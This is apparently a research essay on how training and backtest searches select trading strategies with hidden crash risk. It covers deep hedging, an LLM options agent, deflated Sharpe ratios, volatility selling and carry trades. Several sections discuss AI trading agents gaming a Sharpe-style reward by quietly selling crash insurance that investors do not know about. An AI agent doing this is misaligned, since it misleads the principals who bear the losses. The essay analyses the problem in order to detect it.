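The best experimental evidence that training can lead to strategies with hidden tail risk comes from agents meant to reduce risk. A bank that has sold an option usually hedges it by trading the underlying share. In delta hedging, the standard method, the bank holds enough shares to offset small changes in the option's value. In deep hedging, a neural network learns how to trade from simulated markets instead.

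Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) noted in *Deep Hedging* that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so it would seem to a machine that "selling puts and being long the market is a winning strategy." They analysed an agent with exponential utility, a reward that weights losses more heavily the larger they are. Without trading costs, the agent's best strategy is exactly a true hedge plus the speculative position it would take if it had nothing to hedge.

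Their remedy changes the training data but not the reward. They first train an agent that has nothing to hedge, so it learns the most attractive speculation in the simulated market. Then they give more weight to the simulated price paths where this speculation does badly, until no trade has an expected profit after costs. A hedging agent trained on the reweighted paths has no incentive to speculate.

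They tested this on a digital call, an option that pays a fixed sum if the price ends above the strike. The agent trained on reweighted paths had a narrower spread of profits and losses than the original agent. When they shifted the market's behaviour slightly against the original agent, its results became much worse, while the other agent's hardly changed. The method works for hedging because a hedger does not need to earn a premium, but an agent trained to earn a return would have nothing to learn from such data.

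François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, showed how much the objective matters. Each agent had sold a three-month call option for 3.16 on an index worth 100. It could trade only the index and cash, and could borrow up to 100. The agents trained on 400,000 price paths simulated from a model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. Each minimised the CVaR of its hedging error, and they differed only in how many of the worst outcomes the CVaR covered. The speculative part in the table is the agent's position minus the delta hedge.

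| Outcomes that count in training | Average profit of the speculative part | Rank correlation with delta hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

The agents that trained on the worst half of outcomes or more had mostly abandoned hedging for speculation. They earned high average profits, but their results had what François and colleagues call a "very fat left tail". The figures would fit an agent that borrows to its limit and holds about one unit of the index throughout, although the hedge initially requires only about half a unit. The agents that trained on the worst 15% or less behaved like improved delta hedgers. François and colleagues tested nothing between 50% and 15%, so the behaviour could change anywhere in that range.

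This is a clear case of an agent learning a tail exposure that depends on its reward, even without options to trade or a crash missing from its training data. The reward was not a Sharpe ratio, though. An objective that covers 99% of outcomes is close to average profit, and an agent rewarded for average profit can be expected to buy a rising index with borrowed money.

Researchers usually test for such speculation by checking whether the risk measure rates the speculative part as less risky than doing nothing. If it does, they call that part statistical arbitrage. This test can miss heavy speculation. The agent trained on the worst 50% of outcomes speculated as heavily as the others, but its measured risk of +0.07 was slightly too high to count as statistical arbitrage. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) applied a similar test to agents that hedge with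 options and found no statistical arbitrage, because every measured risk was positive. This result is reassuring, but a positive value alone does not rule out speculation.

### An options agent with few wins and large gains

An agent that can trade options does not necessarily end up selling crash insurance. Xie and Liu (2026), in *SOTA*, trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to trade options on nine large American companies and an S&P 500 fund. The model chooses among nine types of strategy, and fixed rules determine the contracts and position sizes. Its reward is the change in log wealth after costs.

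Over a six-month test the agent returned 18.3%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 and a maximum drawdown of 9.0%. Five rule-based and machine-learning baselines lost between 5% and 55%. Only 29% of the agent's trades made money, but the average win was 4.68 times the average loss. The average trade therefore earned about two-thirds as much as the average losing trade lost (0.29 × 4.68 − 0.71 ≈ 0.65). A put seller typically has the reverse pattern, with many small wins and a few large losses.

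The agent's Sortino ratio of 4.77 supports the same conclusion. It is three times the agent's Sharpe ratio, but would be only about one and a half times that Sharpe ratio if daily returns were normally distributed.

Xie and Liu first trained the agent to imitate a stronger model's trades, using the 144 of 1,000 simulated records with a Sharpe ratio above 0.75. In those records, selling volatility looked better than buying it. Iron condors, which sell a put and a call and buy cheaper options further out as protection, made money 63% of the time. Long straddles, which buy a put and a call at about the same strike, made money only 31% of the time and lost money overall. After imitation alone, the agent's average win was 0.97 times its average loss. RL with the same information raised this ratio to 1.36, and RL without news in the agent's inputs raised it to 4.68. At least in this case, RL moved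 the agent away from a put seller's pattern.

This is good evidence against a general drift towards negative skew, but it comes from one training run and six months of trading. Xie and Liu evaluated each saved version of the agent on the test period and reported the version from step 20, so the returns are probably inflated. A stop-loss at 60% of the entry premium also keeps losing trades small, although the baselines traded under the same rule and their average wins were at most 1.89 times their average losses. Every volatility-selling strategy available to the agent had a capped loss, so it could not have sold unprotected puts as Lo's hypothetical fund did, even if the reward had favoured it.

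## How does searching many strategies select for risks missing from the data?

Xie and Liu ran a small search when they chose among saved versions of their options agent. Developers run much larger searches when they compare hundreds of rewards, settings or trading rules and keep whichever has the best backtest. Such a search favours lucky strategies, including those that have not crashed yet. Statisticians have good corrections for most kinds of luck, but these use the same data as the search, so they cannot account for a crash that is not in the data.

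### The best of many worthless strategies

Lo calculated how good the best of several worthless funds would look. He assumed that the funds' scores, a form of Sharpe ratio, vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one. The best of 5 such funds has an expected score of 1.16, and the best of 30 has 2.04. The standard deviation of the best score also falls, from 0.67 with 5 funds to 0.50 with 30, so a wider search produces a winner that looks both better and more reliable.

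Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, give an approximate formula for any number of trials, which they call the false strategy theorem. If N independent strategies are all worthless, and V is the variance of their measured Sharpe ratios, the expected highest ratio is

S₀ ≈ √V × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Z⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Over a record of Y years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1/√Y. The table uses Lo's values for 5 and 30 trials and the formula for the rest.

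| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, 1-year record | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, 5-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

The highest Sharpe ratio expected by chance grows slowly with the number of strategies tried, but it has no upper limit. No Sharpe ratio, however high, can therefore prove skill unless the number of trials is known. Many investors halve the ratio from a backtest, but Bailey and López de Prado say this rule of thumb has no scientific basis.

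In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) warn against trying more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily data, because the best is then likely to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by chance. In one demonstration, their program tested combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction on random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used for the search and −0.18 on new data.

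### Correcting for trials, skew and fat tails

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) introduced in a paper of that name, corrects for both the number of trials and the shape of the returns:

DSR = Z[(S − S₀)√(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + ¼(γ₄ − 1)S²)].

Here S is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, S₀ is the expected maximum from the previous formula, n is the number of returns and Z is the normal distribution function. γ₃ is the skewness and γ₄ is the kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. If S is positive, negative skew and fat tails both increase the denominator and lower the score, because the measured ratio is less certain when a few large losses can change it a lot.

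López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns and a Sharpe ratio of 0.458 a month, or 1.59 a year. With only one trial, S₀ is zero and the numerator is 0.458 × √23, or 2.20. If the returns were normal, the denominator would be 1.05 and the score would be 0.982, which passes. But the fund's returns have a skewness of −2.45 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which raise the denominator to 1.61 and lower the score to 0.913, which fails. A third year of similar returns would raise the score to 0.953.

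Correcting for both the number of trials and non-normal returns can fail a strategy that would pass with only one of the corrections. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a programming tutorial, considers a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The strategy is the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5, and it scores 0.90. If it were the best of only 60 trials, it would score 0.935 and still fail, but with normal returns and the same 60 trials it would score 0.969 and pass.

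López de Prado also used the method to choose a mix of hedge fund styles from index returns between 2000 and 2011. The mix with the highest annual Sharpe ratio, 2.83, had a skewness of −1.45. When he instead maximised the corrected score, without adjusting for multiple trials, the mix had a Sharpe ratio of 2.45 and a skewness of −0.23. In this sample, choosing by the plain Sharpe ratio produced a mix with much more negative skew.

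However, the formula uses the skewness of the recorded returns, which can be zero or positive for a strategy that will lose heavily in a crash. Over 36 months without a crash, the earlier strategy that usually gains 1% a month but occasionally loses 49% would have a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.997, even if it were the best of 100 trials.

### Splitting the same history many ways

Many developers hold back part of the data and test the winning strategy on it. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) object that researchers usually know how markets behaved in the held-back period, and that the test ignores how many strategies they tried. Bailey and colleagues propose estimating the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the probability that the strategy that performs best in one part of the data ranks below the median of all the candidates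 in the rest.

To estimate the PBO, an analyst puts the returns of every strategy tried into a table, with one column per strategy and one row per period. The analyst then cuts the table into, say, 16 blocks of consecutive rows, using 8 for selection and the other 8 for testing. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose the 8 selection blocks, the analyst picks the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half and finds its rank in the test half. The PBO is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks in the lower half, and a customary rule is to reject anything above 5%. In one of the paper's examples, the PBO was 74%. The chosen strategies had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 in the selection half, but about 78% of their ratios in the test half were negative.

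The economist Halbert White's reality check is an older method for the same problem. It adjusts every strategy's returns so that none has an average advantage over a benchmark, then resamples the returns of all the strategies together many times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the best strategy does at least as well as the actual winner did. Resampling the strategies together also accounts for similarities between them, whereas the false strategy theorem assumes they are independent.

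Both methods only rearrange historical data. If none of the 16 blocks contains a crash, a strategy that sells crash insurance tends to rank near the top in both halves of every split, and its PBO will be close to zero. If one block contains a crash, that block falls in the test half of 50% of the splits. In those splits the analyst picks the insurance seller before the crash appears in the test half. If the loss is large enough to push the strategy below the median there, the PBO rises to around 50%, so one crash in the data can be enough to expose the strategy.

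### Fitted noise and missing crashes

Researchers often use "overfitting" for two different faults. The first is fitting a pattern that was only noise, so the strategy's advantage disappears on new data, whatever the market does. The second is choosing a strategy whose crash has not happened yet. Its premiums are real and continue on new data until the crash, so testing it in another calm period makes it look better.

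Suppose a developer tests 100 strategies on three years of monthly data, and none of them has a true average return above zero. The returns of ninety are just noise. The other ten have the 1% gains and 49% losses described above, and each loses in a different kind of crash. The best of the noise strategies will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. But there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten insurance sellers will get through the three years without a crash, and any that does will have a ratio of around 3.5. The search will almost certainly pick an insurance seller, although only a tenth of the candidates are insurance sellers.

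The developer then tests the winner on another year of data. A noise strategy would have about a 16% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1, while the insurance seller has a 78% chance of another year without a crash. If all ten strategies insured against the same crash, the search would pick one of them only about half the time, because a crash in the data would expose them all. A search is therefore most dangerous when the candidates can fail in many different ways.

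Strategies selected by a search can perform much worse in use than in backtests. Bailey and López de Prado cite a study of exchange-traded funds launched in the United States between 1993 and 2014 to track newly designed indexes. The funds' strategies beat the market by about 5% a year in backtests, but roughly matched it after launch. Selection on noise would produce this drop, although competition may also have removed some real advantages.

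A search can also select for a market trend. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, tested 232 simple rules on eight exchange-traded funds, and only four passed the first stage. These four used the same signal in opposite directions, buying after either a 20-day fall or a 20-day rise. The signal therefore held no information, and the rules had passed because holding the funds was profitable during that period. Zhang tested three of the rules further, and all three failed on the next sample.

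### A language model that found crash insurance

In Zhang's main system, a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code decides which of them pass. In its thirteenth run on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, the model proposed selling put spreads that expire the same day. The seller of a put spread sells one put and buys a cheaper one with a strike further below the market, which caps the loss. The rule was to sell on Mondays and Tuesdays when the premium exceeded 10% of the distance between the two strikes, which is the most the spread can pay out.

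| | Discovery | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade, as a share of the maximum payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

This is close to the central hypothesis. An automated search picked a rule that sells a form of crash insurance, and the rule's Sharpe ratio was even higher in the second sample. A developer who had stopped there would have put the rule into use. But the result is weak evidence of what a model would choose from a full range of positions, because the current version of the system offers only two option structures, and one is a sold put spread.

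The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of data has a standard error of about 1.4, so part of the fall may be chance. The rule could also have fitted noise, for example by trading only on certain weekdays.

Zhang learned more from a simpler rule that sold put spreads on an S&P 500 fund every day. Before costs, 95.2% of its trades made money. The losses came mainly on the first day of a market shock, which usually followed a calm day. Skipping the trade after a market move of 1% or more made the results worse, because by then option prices had risen and selling was most profitable. The rule passed both the discovery and validation stages, but Zhang did not promote it because its profit after removing the effect of the market's rise was not reliably above zero.

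The worst weeks for this type of trade were in April 2024, August and September 2024, and March and April 2025. The data include these short shocks but, as Zhang acknowledges, no bear market like that of 2022. An analyst can therefore use the data to estimate the seller's losses in a sudden shock, but not in a long decline.

### How widely language models search

Language models make large searches easy. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (2026) recovered the records of one project that used models to look for signals that predict returns. One set-up tested 289 candidates in 20 rounds and kept 67. Two others generated 887 and 876 proposals and kept 20 and 11, respectively. If all the candidates were worthless and independent, the best of 289 would have an expected score of about 2.9 on Lo's scale, and the best of 887 about 3.2. Many of the candidates were probably similar, which would lower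 these figures somewhat.

The number of recorded trials may also understate how much searching took place. *From Hypotheses to Factors* (2026) points out that an agent free to change the features, code, data splits or evaluation rules can get strong results from uncontrolled search. Published results often omit the details needed to check for this. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes one system with a reported return of 53.17% on large Shanghai-listed companies. The system's developers did not report trading costs, how they executed trades or how they split the data.

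Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every strategy a model tests and uses the true number of trials to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. In searches of up to 100 candidates with two language models, no strategy passed the full set of tests, which included years of held-back data. Passive benchmarks passed, so the tests were not impossibly strict. But a passive holding of shares can lose heavily in a crash, so passing these tests is not evidence of low tail risk.

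The choice of assets can hide losses too. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests with the FINSABER framework, in which much of language models' apparent outperformance vanished after controls for look-ahead and survivorship bias. Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that still exist, which leaves out many of the worst losses. Lo describes the same problem in hedge fund databases, few of which keep the records of funds that have closed.

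### When the model remembers the crash

A language model can also do well in a backtest because it has read what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain a piece of news and later articles about the market's reaction, so a model can learn to link the two. The researchers measure this by asking a model about a company at a particular time without giving it any news or financial data. If the model still predicts a rise or a fall, the prediction must come from its training data.

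Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, developed a method that weakens the influence of remembered outcomes on a model's answers without retraining the model. They tested it on five fairly small models trading the shares of five very large companies. For the model most affected, the method cut the average return by 67.1% in the period covered by its training data. In 2025, after that period, the three larger models' returns stayed within $8,000 of their original level. This suggests that the method mostly removed memory and left trading ability intact.

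Such memory could hide tail risk even when the backtest includes a crash. In a backtest, a model that has memorised the March 2020 fall in share prices might sell options profitably until February and then stop. Its record would show only a small loss in a severe crash, although the model could not predict the next one. None of these papers tests this directly, but it follows from the kind of memory they describe.

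The corrections for searching do not detect leakage either. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used future prices, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and PBO tests with a Sharpe ratio of 35, because its advantage was large and consistent throughout the data. Gencay's system therefore gives the model no tools that use future data, but this cannot remove what the model has already memorised.

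Testing only on data from after the model's training avoids that problem but makes the missing-crash problem worse, because such records are short.

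## Is selling volatility a fair trade or a gamed reward?

The put spreads that Zhang's language model proposed are one way of selling volatility, which means earning premiums from positions that lose money when prices move sharply. An agent that learns to do this may have found a legitimate business or a flaw in its reward. To tell which, we need to know whether the premiums fairly compensate for the losses and who bears those losses.

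### Who pays the premium

The variance risk premium is the average gap between implied volatility, the size of the price swings that option prices imply, and the actual volatility that follows. A common measure of implied volatility is the VIX, an index based on S&P 500 options that covers the next 30 days. Swedroe's *Volatility Risk Endures* puts the gap at about 4 percentage points between 1996 and 2012. Implied volatility was higher than actual volatility 85% of the time from 1990 to 2014. *Generating Income and Managing Risk*, from the options exchange Cboe, which has an interest in promoting the trade, gives an average gap of 3.33 points since 2013.

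Option buyers pay this premium, and many of them are investors who want to protect their shares. For years the sellers were mostly dealers, who cannot hedge perfectly and charge for the risk they keep. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) argue in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* that options were overpriced because other investors found it hard to sell them. If selling had been easy, people willing to bear crash risk for less would have pushed prices down.

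The evidence comes from synthetic puts, which reproduce a put's payoff by trading the index every day. If shareholders in general demanded high returns for bearing crash losses, synthetic puts should have had a negative alpha, earning less than their market exposure justified. Yet from 1926 to 2022 their alpha was indistinguishable from zero, even though they gained strongly in the five most extreme market falls. Real puts had a clearly negative alpha for much of the period after 1987. This suggests that real puts were overpriced because of frictions in the options market rather than a general dread of crashes, although investors may also have feared a disaster that daily trading could not hedge.

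The overpricing seems to have ended around 2012. Buyers of puts with strikes 5% below the market had an information ratio (the Sharpe ratio of the part of their return unrelated to the market) of −0.6 before May 2012 and +0.09 afterwards. Dealers stopped being net sellers at about the same time. Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026) summarises a June 2026 revision that uses data to 2025 and reaches the same conclusion.

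Cboe's figure of 3.33 points can still be right. Volatility rises when shares fall, so a volatility seller takes on market risk and should be compensated for it. Dew-Becker and Giglio find that the remaining premium is no larger than this compensation. *Systematic Variance Risk Everywhere in Equity Option Markets* (Dickerson, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) finds that investors pay to avoid variance risk in index, share and fund options, so the matter is not settled. But if the premium did shrink, an agent trained on prices from 1990 to 2010 would have learned to sell options for a large premium, and would later have carried the same crash exposure for a much smaller one.

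### The long-run record

Cboe calculates an index of a simple strategy that sells S&P 500 puts every month, with strikes at the market price, and holds Treasury bills as collateral. The table combines Cboe's promotional figures from 1986 with its factsheet for the period since 2007 (Cboe, 2025).

| | Put selling, July 1986 to August 2023 | S&P 500, same period | Put selling, January 2007 to September 2025 | S&P 500, same period |
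|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 9.4% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Annual volatility | 10.3% | 15.4% | 10.9% | 15.5% |

Oleg Bondarenko's *Historical Performance of Put-Writing Strategies* (2019) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.65 for put selling over more than 32 years to the end of 2018, against 0.49 for the S&P 500. Since 2007, put selling has had the lower ratio, at 0.49 against 0.60 for the index. The worst drawdown was 32.7% for put selling and 50.9% for the index.

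Put selling had a beta of 0.61 over this later period. An investor with 61% in the index and the rest in Treasury bills would have earned about 5.7 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate, compared with 5.3 for the put seller, and would also have lost about a third at worst. So the strategy returned roughly as much as its market exposure alone would have, as Dew-Becker and Giglio's results would suggest.

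The strategy survived the volatility spikes of August 2024 and April 2025 without lasting damage. It gained 17.8% in 2024, when the S&P 500 gained 25.0%, and 8.3% in the year to September 2025. These results come from a seller with full collateral, so they are weak evidence of how sellers who borrow would fare.

### What margin calls do to the returns

Sellers of options further from the market did much better in older data. *Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) studied options on S&P 500 futures from January 1985 to May 2001. Selling puts struck 10% below the market earned an average of 59.1% of the premium each month, but lost 20 times the premium in the worst month. Selling strangles with strikes 10% either side of the market earned an average of 52.7% a month. The paper reports a best annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, for a sold strangle, although its monthly figure of 0.548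 for the 10% strangle annualises to 1.90.

Few sellers could have earned these returns. The gap between buying and selling prices cut the average return on sold puts by 4 to 7 percentage points a month. Margin calls did more damage. An exchange makes a put seller deposit the option's current price plus 15% of the index, minus any amount by which the index exceeds the strike, subject to a minimum. Suppose the index is at 100 and a put with a strike of 95 costs 1. The deposit is 1 + 15 − 5, or 11. If the index falls to 92 and the put's price rises to 5, the deposit becomes 5 + 13.8, or 18.8. A seller who cannot find the extra money has to close the position at a loss, and gains nothing if the market then recovers.

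Santa-Clara and Saretto simulated an investor who chose the best mix of shares, cash and sold strangles with strikes 5% from the market. The portfolio earned 2.7% a month, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.474, when margin calls were ignored, but lost 1.0% a month when they were included. A trading simulator that leaves out margin calls would therefore reward an agent for the 2.7% gain, even though an investor facing margin calls would have lost money.

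The paper opens with a letter from the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, whose funds had sold puts on the S&P 500. When the market fell sharply on 27 October 1997, the funds could not meet their margin requirements. He told investors that their equity appeared to be wiped out, and that the funds might have survived if they could have delayed liquidation one more day.

### February 2018

Some products let ordinary investors sell volatility without trading options. The best known was XIV, an exchange-traded note from Credit Suisse designed to return the opposite of each day's percentage move in VIX futures. Volatility was unusually low in 2017, so such products gained steadily and attracted many investors, according to Loomis Sayles' *How the Spike in Volatility Punctured the Short Vol Trade*.

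The products were dangerous because they had to restore their exposure every day. Suppose an inverse product has $100 of assets and has sold $100 of futures. If futures rise 30%, its assets fall to $70 and the futures it has sold are now worth $130, so it must buy $60 of futures to be short only $70. A product designed to return L times the daily move must buy L(L − 1)x of futures per dollar of assets after a rise of x. This is 2x both for an inverse product (L = −1) and for one that doubles the daily move (L = 2), so both buy after a rise, and their buying can push futures up further. The problem is worse when futures start at a low level, because a ten-point rise is 80% from 12.5 but 40% from 25.

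On 1 February 2018 the VIX touched 12.59. Shares fell over the next few days, and on Monday 5 February the S&P 500 lost 113 points, about 4%. McMillan (2018) reports in *XIV* that the VIX rose from 17.31 to 37.32 that day. About three points of the rise came in the 15 minutes after the stock market closed at 4 p.m. The VIX reached 50.3 on 6 February. Short-volatility products lost more than 90% of their value in one day, and CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* attributes the collapse to rebalancing in a highly concentrated market.

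XIV's terms let Credit Suisse end the note if it fell more than 80% in a day. The bank did so, and XIV last traded on 20 February, according to BS Capital Markets' *Volatility Apocalypse*.

Shares had fallen only about a fifth as far as on the worst day of October 1987. Cboe's fully collateralised put strategy, which also sells volatility, lost 5.9% over all of 2018. Its design matters here because it holds enough cash to meet every claim on the puts it sells and never has to buy them back while their price is rising.

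Premialab's *The Options Experts who Think Vol Selling is a Broken Trade* reports that exchange-traded funds that sell equity volatility have grown from $15 billion to more than $80 billion since early 2022, and that banks' automated strategies may hold another $92 billion. These totals do not show how much leverage the sellers use, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in the next volatility spike.

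### The case for a fair premium

Somebody has to bear crash losses, and Lempérière and colleagues point out that investors who dislike negative skew will demand a higher return for holding it. Across share indices in 27 countries, they found that more volatile markets had slightly lower Sharpe ratios (a correlation of −0.27). Volatility alone therefore doesn't explain why shares earn a premium, but crash risk might. A similar argument applies to currency carry trades.

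Lo's example of catastrophe reinsurers shows how the business can be run honestly, with known risks and capital set aside. But a reinsurer can spread its risk over hurricanes and earthquakes, which are largely unrelated, whereas a market crash hits most sellers of crash insurance at once. In a model Lo uses to illustrate this, a shock common to all funds arrives with a probability of 0.1% per period. The correlation between two funds is below 0.01 overall but about 0.91 when the shock arrives. A seller of crash insurance who relies on the diversification seen in data from calm periods will therefore hold far too little capital.

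The capital needed is easy to calculate. Suppose the strike is a fraction k of the index, and the seller's capital is the strike divided by a leverage figure L. Ignoring premiums and interest, the seller is wiped out at expiry if the index has fallen by

1 − k(1 − 1/L).

In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) calculate that Lo's hypothetical fund had leverage of about 7 and that exchange rules allow about 10. The results below are for strikes 7% below the market.

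| Leverage | Fall in the index that wipes out the seller |
|---|---|
| 1 (fully funded) | 100% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 7 (Lo's fund) | 20% |
| 10 (approximate limit) | 16% |

Jurek and Stafford also asked what return would fairly compensate an investor. They found that selling puts with leverage of about 2 closely matched the pre-fee returns and drawdowns of a broad hedge fund index from 1996 to 2010. To calculate the lowest return at which an investor would hold this position, they modelled one whose dislike of losses grows faster than the losses themselves, in a market where a month as bad as October 1987 has a probability of 0.2%.

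| Basis of the calculation | Fair annual return above the risk-free rate |
|---|---|
| Market beta alone | 3.0% |
| Full loss pattern, tiny holding | 4.1% |
| Full loss pattern, 35% of the portfolio | 6.9% |
| Full loss pattern, 50% of the portfolio | 8.7% |

The fair price of this risk therefore depends on who holds it. The hedge fund index earned 6.3% after fees, which looks excellent compared with 3.0% but is too little for an investor with a third or more of a portfolio in such funds. Put selling earned about 10% before fees. That is 3.3 points above the fair return for an investor with a 35% allocation and 1.5 points above it for one with a 50% allocation, though neither surplus is clearly distinguishable from luck.

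In one comparison, they chose four put-selling strategies to have the same average return. The strategy with strikes closest to the market, about 4% below it, used leverage of 1.7, and the one with the furthest strikes, about 13% below, used 3.6. Moving the strikes further from the market lowered the beta from 0.53 to 0.22, along with the volatility and the worst drawdown. A Sharpe reward would therefore have favoured the furthest strikes. But by the formula above, that strategy fails if the index falls 37% before expiry, while the one with the closest strikes survives a fall of up to 60%.

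### The case for gaming

Rajan argued in 2005 that managers gain from concealed tail risk while investors bear most of the crash losses. Investors can see returns but not the risk, so a manager who quietly adds tail risk looks better than one who does not, and careful managers lose clients. Managers also have a reason to hold the same positions as their peers, because failing in a crash harms a manager's reputation less when everyone else fails too.

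Jurek and Stafford's figures fit part of this account. After fees, hedge fund investors earned about 4 percentage points a year less than they could have earned from mechanical put selling with similar risk. Many were paying for skill when their returns came from selling insurance against market falls. This doesn't show that managers hid anything, and some may have believed the returns came from skill.

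A developer who compares AI agents by their Sharpe ratios is in the same position as Rajan's investors. The agent loses nothing in a crash, and the developer may not lose much either if clients supplied the money.

Whether someone is gaming a reward is a separate question from whether the options are fairly priced. Brookings' imaginary manager Oz sold contracts at exactly fair odds and still exploited his investors through his fees. But a dealer with enough capital who sold overpriced puts before 2012 was doing good business.

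### Telling the two apart

Four questions help to separate a fair premium from a gamed reward. They concern the principal, meaning the person whose money is at risk.

*Does the principal know of the exposure?* A reinsurer's shareholders know of it, but the investors in Lo's fund would not have known. Publishing a product's terms does not always make its investors aware of the risk. XIV's risks followed from its published design, but BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled* describes an "information chasm" between XIV's retail investors and volatility specialists.

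*Is there capital to cover the losses?* For a simple put seller, this can be calculated with the formula above. For an agent with complicated positions, the developer would have to revalue them under a large fall and include the margin calls during the fall.

Jurek and Stafford use their model to try to work out whether the principal would choose the position after taking every possible loss into account, which a profitable backtest cannot show.

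A developer can rerun a backtest with the agent forced to buy puts that cap its losses. If the profit disappears, it was probably a premium for crash risk. In the three-state market described earlier, ruling out any crash loss more than halved the best Sharpe ratio. Failing this test doesn't prove gaming, because a reinsurer that bought cover for all its risks would have no profit left either. The test separates skill from a risk premium, and a failure becomes evidence of gaming when somebody is charging for skill or has not told the principal about the risk.

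The most serious objection is that nobody knows the true probability of a crash, so nobody can say what a fair premium would be or whether the principal should accept it. Santa-Clara and Saretto tried to get round this by asking how frequent crashes would have to be to deter an investor from selling options. They added copies of the October 1987 crash to their data. Even with three such crashes in 17 years, a fairly cautious investor would have sold puts. They estimated that option premiums made sense only if there were about five crashes in that period, or a probability of 2.5% a month.

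The 17 years of data do not firmly rule out a 2.5% monthly chance of a crash, since at that rate there would be a 3.6% chance of seeing one crash or none. The longer record is stronger evidence against it, because October 1987 was the fourth-worst month since 1802, and a 2.5% chance would imply about 60 months that bad in two centuries. But the longer record only tests whether crashes like 1987 could be more frequent, and a future crash could also be larger. Jurek and Stafford acknowledge that a slightly worse left tail would noticeably raise the return an investor should require, and that the people who set option prices may believe in such a tail.

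The objection is therefore a serious problem for the third question, where the best available answer is a range. It matters much less for the first two, because a developer can tell clients that an agent is selling crash insurance, and that a 20% fall would wipe out their money, without knowing how likely such a fall is.

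## Are currency carry returns payment for crash risk?

An agent barred from trading options can still earn small, steady gains at the risk of a sudden loss through the currency carry trade. In this trade, an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate (the funding currency) and lends in one with a high rate (the investment currency). The investor keeps the difference between the two rates unless the investment currency falls against the funding currency.

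### How the trade makes and loses money

Suppose an investor borrows yen worth $100 at 0.5%, converts them to dollars and lends the dollars at 5%. If the exchange rate is unchanged after a year, the investor has $105 and owes yen worth $100.50, for a profit of $4.50. A 4.5% rise in the yen over the year would erase that profit.

Leverage does not change this break-even point, because it multiplies gains and losses by the same factor. However, a more leveraged investor can survive only a smaller move.

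| Position as a multiple of capital | Year's gain if the exchange rate is unchanged | Year's result if the yen rises 10% | Immediate rise in the yen that wipes out the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | −5.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 22.5% | −27.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 45% | −55.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | −111% | 5% |

According to a theory called uncovered interest parity, the investment currency should fall by just enough, on average, to cancel the interest gain. In practice it hasn't, which is why the trade has made money. One explanation is that the profit compensates investors for occasional crashes.

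### Interest rates and skew

The classic evidence comes from *Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2009), which measured the skewness of daily exchange-rate changes in each quarter for eight currencies against the dollar from 1986 to 2006. It then tested whether the gap between a country's interest rate and the US rate predicted the currency's return and skewness in the next quarter, after allowing for fixed differences between countries.

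When the quarterly interest gap was one percentage point wider, the next quarter's return was 2.17 points higher (with a standard error of 0.78) and skewness was 0.24 lower (0.04). Under uncovered interest parity, the first figure would be zero. Because the return includes the interest itself, a figure above 1 means high-rate currencies also tended to rise. The link between interest rates and skewness also holds between countries. The yen had the lowest interest rates and an average skewness of +0.32, while the Australian dollar had high rates and an average skewness of −0.32.

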